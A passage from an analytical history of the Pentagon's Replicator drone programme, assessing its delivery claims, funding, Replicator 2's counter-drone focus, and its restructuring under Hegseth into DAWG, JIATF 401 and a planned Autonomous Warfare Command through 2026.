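
The last of these, which would let a large number of drones do more together than they could separately, was also the least mature. According to the Defense Writers Group transcript of the November 2023 breakfast, a reporter told Hicks about a boat builder who could make 500 vessels fall into formation "tomorrow" but was a long way from the complicated behavior the department wanted. Hicks replied that software improves much faster than vehicles do, and pointed to Task Force 59, a Navy unit in the Middle East where engineers and sailors were testing such systems together. When the department announced the second tranche a year later, it had nine months left to get the software working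 across equipment from many manufacturers.

By then the department had considered more than 500 companies for Replicator contracts and major subcontracts. It had made awards to over 30, and more than 50 others were working as subcontractors. Three-quarters of the companies with awards were "nontraditional" defense contractors, a change from the department's usual suppliers. Nontraditional contractors are not necessarily new to defense, and Hicks and Sherman say only that "many" were getting their first contract with the department. These counts also don't show how the money was divided, and one product made up a large part of the purchase.

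Officials said in August 2024 that more than 1,000 Switchblade 600s were in the pipeline, according to Axios' *To best China, Pentagon must shed "the same old mindsets"* (2024). The department never publicly defined "multiple thousands", but the phrase can hardly mean fewer than 2,000. A single loitering munition from an established supplier would make up about half the total or more if the goal was 2,000, and at least a third if it was 3,000. The department could therefore meet its numerical goal largely with a weapon the Army already wanted, while the boats and collaborative software, which better fitted the description "all-domain" autonomy, added much less to the count.

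### Choosing a second problem

Hicks had always intended to repeat the process, and in 2024 she and Grady began looking for the next subject, much more openly than the first time. The steering group and its working group examined several options with the services, the combatant commands and the Joint Staff. Hicks called each service secretary before Austin signed the order, to avoid more complaints about being surprised.

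The criteria were similar to those for Replicator 1, and Austin picked defense against small drones. He had commanded troops in Iraq when cheap roadside bombs were killing and maiming thousands of Americans, and he saw drones as a similar threat. In January 2024 an attack on a base in Jordan killed three American soldiers. Hicks said a few days later that it was about the 165th attack on US forces in that campaign, most of them by drone. Small drones had also been appearing over military bases in the United States.

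Austin's memo of September 27, 2024 set Replicator 2's goal of protecting the "most critical installations and force concentrations". Hicks had hoped to have the announcement ready that summer, but it still came only 13 months into the 18 that the 2023 charter had set aside for each problem. Replicator 2 is decent evidence that Hicks could get the department's leaders to choose a problem together. However, they chose it before anyone knew whether the first round would meet its deadline, so they could not yet have learned much from the result.

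### "On track"

Hicks gave two ways to judge Replicator in a January 2024 interview at a technology summit hosted by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The firm published the interview as *Collaborative Disruption at the DoD with Kathleen Hicks and Sharon Weinberger* (2024). One test was whether thousands of systems arrived in multiple domains on time. The other, which she called "the real payoff", was whether the department could use the same approach elsewhere and "transform the system". She made both arguments for the rest of her term, and they need different evidence.

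Her message about deliveries hardly changed for a year. At the same summit on January 30, she said, "today, we are on track to meet Replicator's goals", according to the Department of Defense's *Hicks Makes Case That Effective Defense Innovation Is Moving Forward* (2024). The department had chosen its first systems by then, but it didn't ask Congress for the money to buy most of them until the next day.

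Hicks reported more progress on August 7 in a speech called "Structuring Change to Last", at the conference where she had launched Replicator a year earlier. The first systems had reached troops in May, within weeks of the public announcement, and the first units had finished training on them. Breaking Defense quotes her saying contracts had already reached "the nine-figures", or at least $100 million. The department's news story has "billions", which can't be right for Replicator, since the whole initiative was to cost $1 billion. Some competitive awards had taken three to four months from the time Congress provided the money, which she said was about 66% shorter than usual.

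These were signs of progress, but she did not say how many systems had arrived. In her last major speech, on January 10, 2025, she again said Replicator was "on track to meet our stated goal." Senior Pentagon officials made the same claim in *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* (Robertson, 2025). They may well have been right, but with more than seven months to go, this was still a forecast by the people responsible for the program, and outsiders had no delivery figures to check it against.

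### Whether the Pentagon had changed

Hicks also made broader claims about process and culture. In August 2024 she said over 200 programs had used two faster acquisition routes, one for rapid prototyping and fielding and the other for software. The Department of Defense's *Defense Community Increasing Pace of Innovation, Hicks Says* (2024) reports that $57 billion had gone through them, nearly 40% of it in fiscal 2024. She said the routes had cut delivery times by up to six years in some cases.

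The growth is striking, and Replicator is small by comparison, at less than 2% of that sum. But Hicks did not create these routes. In the fact sheet that accompanied the speech, the Department of Defense dates the first to December 2019 and the second to early fiscal 2021, which began before she took office. She could fairly take credit for getting people to use them. The spending doesn't show whether the equipment arrived sooner or worked better, and "up to six years" is the best case rather than the typical one. The most useful figure in the fact sheet may be that 75% of the software programs were delivering updates less than six months apart.

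Another item was a fund that Congress had set up in December 2021 to help new technology into production. It had spent $550 million on 40 projects. The fact sheet lists everything the department was doing to buy technology faster, and it can't show how much of that was due to Hicks.

Defense Daily's *Hicks* (2024) reports that Hicks attributed much of Replicator's progress to getting military and civilian officials to confirm more quickly that a system met a command's needs. That improvement is believable. She also said manufacturers were planning to double or triple their capacity, and that some had already done so. She made a much larger claim when she told the audience that Replicator had changed behavior throughout the defense community. Officials who move quickly because the deputy secretary is watching may return to their old pace when she leaves.

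Hicks seemed aware of this. She said in the August speech that people used to ask her "Can it work?" and now asked "Will it stick?" Tara Murphy Dougherty, chief executive of the defense software company Govini, told Axios that Replicator and the experimentation reserve had "absolutely" been successful but weren't yet part of how the Pentagon normally did business.

Replicator depended heavily on Hicks. "I am bearing the risk on Replicator," she said at a Reagan Institute conference in March 2024, calling it "a very good risk to take", Inside Defense reported. By accepting the blame in advance, she made it safer for other officials to cooperate. She received weekly written updates, attended all the major meetings and, according to Robertson, read every article published about the program. Officials told Robertson that Replicator was on schedule largely because of her effort.

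The advocacy group Public Citizen opposed continuing Replicator, calling it a "mad dash for Silicon Valley's AI weapons", Axios reported. The congressional aides and drone company executives Robertson interviewed mainly complained that it was too small. Hicks told Robertson that the United States still needed to build up its drone industry, which had fallen far behind the Chinese manufacturer DJI. Brose, the Anduril executive who had defended her in 2023, hoped people would one day say that the effort began under Biden but that "the real scale that this got to was delivered by his successors."

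## What became of the program and the agenda after Hicks, 2025 to 2026

The Trump administration did not cancel Replicator when it took over in January 2025. In written testimony to Congress that June, the new Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, credited Replicator 1 with "enormous strides toward delivering and fielding multiple thousands of unmanned systems". Hicks and Sherman rightly quote this as an endorsement, but Hegseth didn't say how many systems had been delivered or fielded, and his wording is consistent with almost any number.

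### What had arrived by the deadline

The best public figure for deliveries comes from T.S. Allen, an Army officer who directed Replicator 1 at DIU until about June 2025. He spoke on August 21, days before the two years were up, at a panel transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *Replicator and Beyond* (2025). Allen said that by the time he left, the team had delivered "hundreds of drones to war fighters" and put thousands more on contract, which were still coming off the assembly line. He called this "a win and sort of mission accomplished."

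Replicator had not yet met Hicks's own test, because she had promised to field thousands of systems, not just contract for them. The first systems had reached troops in May 2024. If the total was still under 1,000 in June 2025, manufacturers would have had to deliver more in the last three months than in the whole previous year to reach even 2,000.

They probably did not. The radio station WTMA (2025) reported that a Congressional Research Service review had also found only "hundreds" of systems fielded by the August deadline. The review's figure may not come from a separate count, since Allen had already used the same word publicly and his figure was two months old by then.

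The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that the program was falling behind. In a passage quoted by Responsible Statecraft, the newspaper described some systems as "unreliable" and others as too expensive or slow to manufacture for the department to buy in quantity. Engineers also had trouble connecting the new systems to existing command structures. Hicks and Sherman offer another possible cause, an interruption in production at AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade 600. The company told investors in March 2025 that high winds and wildfires in Southern California had caused the interruption. Hicks and Sherman note that AeroVironment was only one of several suppliers. But the Switchblade probably made up a large part of the planned total, so a delay there would have mattered a great deal.

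The department said very little about the program. DefenseScoop (2025) quoted a report warning that the lack of information, "either in the classified or unclassified realms", could raise doubts about how well officials had analyzed Replicator's capabilities and costs. If information was missing even in classified form, keeping secrets from China can't fully explain the silence. In November the department did not answer when The Washington Times (2025) asked for the total value of Replicator contracts.

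In June 2026 Hicks and Sherman still could not say whether industry had delivered enough by the end of August 2025 to meet the goal or, if it hadn't, why. They suggest that the department may have reached the goal since then. That is quite possible given how much was on contract, but the promise also included meeting the deadline.

### What the troops got

Allen's account at Brookings gives more detail on what the drones were like to use. In May 2025 an Army brigade commander visited the Replicator office. His brigade had no modern drones when he took command a year earlier. Replicator had since supplied it with Switchblades and two types of small reconnaissance drone, and in exercises he had found them among his most lethal weapons. His staff then spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing.

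Allen also mentioned loitering munitions for the Marines and an Air Force project to make long-range strikes cheaper. He expected Replicator's work on uncrewed boats to matter most in the end. The Navy had wanted a fleet of them before, he said, but Replicator gave it a mandate to change how it bought them, and DIU's open solicitations brought in new suppliers. Allen thought the Navy would probably have the world's largest fleet of uncrewed surface vessels by the late 2020s.

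Software turned out to be harder than hardware. Aditi Kumar, DIU's principal deputy director until early 2025, told the same audience that she wished she had thought about software sooner, and that "we all went to hardware" when Hicks announced the goal of "multiple thousands". Allen's team spent about six months just gathering test and operational data from around the department for developers to use. Hicks had ordered the department to share its data in May 2021, more than two years before Allen joined, but her decrees had evidently not solved the problem.

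Kumar said that coordinating more than about 30 vehicles is much more complex than coordinating a smaller group, and that the department was "not there yet", even with vehicles of the same type. Reports that test boats were blowing up did not trouble her, because she considered such failures part of testing. Her view is reasonable for experimental software, but it also means Replicator's work on collaboration between vehicles was unfinished when the two years ended.

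### Two successors and a much larger budget request

On August 28, 2025, exactly two years after Hicks announced Replicator, Hegseth created Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (JIATF 401) to lead the department's work against drones. He told officials to move Replicator 2's resources into it and to spend the money in collaboration with DIU. In January 2026 the task force announced its "first Replicator 2 purchase", for defense against drones in the United States. The announcement came more than 15 months after Austin ordered the effort, which is slow for an initiative meant to show how quickly the department could move.

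Replicator 1 went to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a new organization under Special Operations Command that some officials and reporters call the Defense Autonomous "Working" Group. Defense One's *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) says the program was "limping along" by 2025 because it lacked a permanent home and consistent funding, amid criticism from Congress. It reports that the Pentagon officially dissolved Replicator late that year.

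Admiral Samuel Paparo, who leads Indo-Pacific Command, gave a more positive account in December. According to Breaking Defense's *'It's alive'* (2025), he and Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said the work was continuing under the new name, with wargames and a move toward larger, longer-range attack drones.

These accounts disagree mainly in tone. The program's name and management changed, but its main customer still wanted the product. The move to larger drones makes sense for the Pacific, where distances are too great for a small weapon like the Switchblade. But the move suggests that the weapon Hicks bought in the largest known quantity was not the one Paparo needed most.

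Funding also grew, though the amount is uncertain. In July 2025 Congress passed a large one-time spending law that included $500 million for attritable autonomous systems. Hicks and Sherman say this made up for the regular 2025 budget that Congress never passed. From their knowledge of the budget lines, they estimate that the law put $4 billion to $8 billion into expanding the kinds of systems Replicator 1 had bought. Analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations counted at least $7.7 billion for such cheap precision weapons. One of the analysts, Michael Horowitz, had helped design Replicator, so neither estimate is fully independent.

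DAWG's own first budget, for fiscal 2026, was $225.9 million, less than half of what Hicks had planned to spend each year. For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. According to the aggregator Puresource News, only about $1 billion of this was in the regular budget, and the other roughly $53 billion depended on another special spending law.

Senate appropriators were wary of that approach. Their 2027 bill added $3 billion for DAWG and $2 billion for JIATF 401 to the regular budget and spread the money across the military services, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*. They wrote in the committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that progress depends on steady funding and that "one-time infusions of cash alone" would not achieve it. Even the $3 billion was three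 times the planned cost of Replicator 1, but the bill left out most of the $54.6 billion requested.

### From coordination to command

Hicks had left the buying to the services and relied on her own attention to keep them moving. Hegseth gradually took the opposite approach. On July 1, 2026, the department created a portfolio manager for unmanned systems who reports to the deputy secretary. The announcement, reprinted as Seapower Magazine's *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), gives the manager "direct oversight and direction" of all unmanned programs and their funding, including the services' programs, DAWG, JIATF 401 and DIU's drone work. The headline of Scanlon (2026), *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*, fairly describes the change.

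Hegseth went further on September 30, when he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities". *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth wants the command to combine procurement with operations, so that troops and engineers can adapt equipment together. He also announced new military career paths for specialists in autonomous systems, whereas Replicator had no permanent staff or careers of its own.

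The command does not exist yet. Hegseth appointed Owen West, who took leave from his job as DIU director, to run a one-year project to set it up, together with Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. In a memo of November 30 the two men set their next deadlines, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*:

- consult Congress about the command's powers by December 31, 2026;
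- nominate a commander by January 7, 2027;
- reach initial operational capability by October 1, 2027.

A new combatant command needs authorization from Congress. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has, but a later secretary could revoke those powers more easily than if Congress had granted them.

In an October 1 memo, the Army directed its vice chief of staff to set up a separate Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, Scanlon (2026) reports in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*. The two commands may complement each other, but the Army's decision came the day after Hegseth promised to bring the military's scattered drone efforts together.

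### The end of the steering group

Hegseth had already abolished the committees through which Hicks ran Replicator. On January 9, 2026, he eliminated the steering group, the working group and a separate council of technology officers in *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026), a memo from the Department of War, the administration's new name for the Department of Defense.

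Hegseth wrote that the department's innovation offices were "a tangle of overlapping organizations and confused authority," that they competed for the same missions, and that companies faced "a maze of competing front doors." He saw the offices as workarounds for a purchasing system that his reforms had made obsolete.

Much of that complaint was fair, and Congress and industry had made similar ones in 2023. The claim that the old system was obsolete is much weaker, because Hegseth had issued his main acquisition directive only two months earlier, and later in 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee still complained of "the lagging pace of acquisitions and procurement of innovative technologies".

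Under the new arrangement, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Emil Michael, is the department's only chief technology officer. He oversees six organizations, including DIU, the CDAO and the research agency DARPA, and chairs a "CTO Action Group" that reviews progress with the services quarterly. This looks a lot like the original steering group, before Hicks took it over. Michael has more power than his predecessor because he supervises the budgets and strategies of these organizations. But he ranks below the deputy secretary, and the services' program offices still do most of the buying. The group also lacks a single problem with a numerical target and a deadline, which Replicator had.

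Starting with the 2028 budget, each of the department's acquisition portfolios must set aside money for adding new technology quickly. If Congress agrees, a promising product would no longer have to wait two years for its own budget line, a problem that Hicks never solved.

Hegseth's memo, which was supposed to "end the confusion", partly reversed Austin's 2023 decision by putting DIU back under the research under secretary on administrative and resource matters, though by law its director keeps a direct relationship with the secretary. Six months later the new portfolio manager also took charge of DIU's drone work, leaving authority over the unit unsettled again.

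### The case that Replicator changed the Pentagon

Hicks made her fullest argument about her legacy in the June 2026 history, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, where she was a fellow. She was also a company director and adviser in the private sector at the time. Hicks and Sherman call Replicator a "point of no return" for defense innovation, but write that it is too soon to say whether drone adoption grew rapidly after it. Their five lessons for reformers are to set ambitious but realistic goals, give people reasons to support the change, lead from the top, stay involved during implementation, and communicate well.

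The first lesson is awkward because the authors can't say whether their own goal was met. They call the goal realistic because of the preparation behind it, but only the delivery figures could confirm that. They are more critical of their communication, conceding that they might have avoided some criticism by disclosing the total cost and the funding plan earlier.

The lesson about leadership is the best supported, and it also most limits Replicator as a model. A questioner at Brookings asked how quickly the department could run 50 such projects at once. Kumar replied that "the constraint is still human leadership". Allen added that a deputy secretary has no time to direct 50 programs personally and that managers as good as Replicator's were scarce.

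Hicks and Sherman hoped to get around this by winning over people who would stay after the political appointees left. They counted on Beck, who was not a political appointee, but West had replaced him at DIU by March 2026. To their credit, the work survived anyway, but it survived because Hegseth and Paparo wanted it, and Hegseth discarded what was supposed to make the process repeatable.

There is better evidence for the more modest claim that Replicator taught parts of the department to work faster. Kumar said the team had left behind a process for helping small companies with cybersecurity and a framework for writing classification rules while a system is still in development. Allen said the services had become comfortable using open solicitations and buying from companies backed by venture capital. He thought they were on track to run the equivalent of "five or six" Replicators on their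 own with the money Congress had provided in July 2025. Both are insiders, but the changes they describe are specific enough for an auditor to check.

Kumar and Allen also agreed with critics that Replicator was too small. Allen said ground forces probably needed ten times what it had delivered. Kumar thought that the quantities were too low to test the supply chain properly and that American drones still cost several times as much as some adversaries' equivalents. She cited a type of drone priced at $150,000 to $200,000 that the department should be able to get for $10,000 to $50,000. At the lower prices, the same budget would buy at least three times as many.

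### Replicator or Ukraine?

The department's later plans are far bigger than Replicator. In November 2025, Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll said the Army would try to buy at least a million drones in two to three years. Hicks and Sherman are "confident that Replicator helped lay the foundation" for whatever these plans achieve.

The war in Ukraine is a more obvious cause. Hegseth cited its lessons when he announced the new command. Allen joined Replicator after a year and a half working on Ukrainian issues, frustrated that the battlefield there was full of drones while American units had almost none. In 2025 President Trump also ordered the department to buy and train with cheap American-made drones. After watching Ukraine for three years, the military would very likely have bought small drones in large numbers even without Replicator. Replicator's influence is more plausible where it left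 behind contracts and suppliers, as with the Navy's boats.

Credit for LUCAS, a cheap one-way attack drone, is harder to assign. By November 2025 Central Command had a squadron of them in the Middle East, and the web version of Hicks and Sherman's history has a photograph of the drones near the top. At Brookings, Kumar described a recently declassified low-cost drone, evidently LUCAS, as a reverse-engineered Shahed, the Iranian design that Russia has fired at Ukraine in large numbers. She said "we started to work on" it, so the work probably began before she left DIU in early 2025. But she didn't say it was part of Replicator, and she had told the audience earlier that DIU also funded autonomous systems outside the initiative. Hicks's department may therefore deserve some credit for LUCAS even if Replicator does not.
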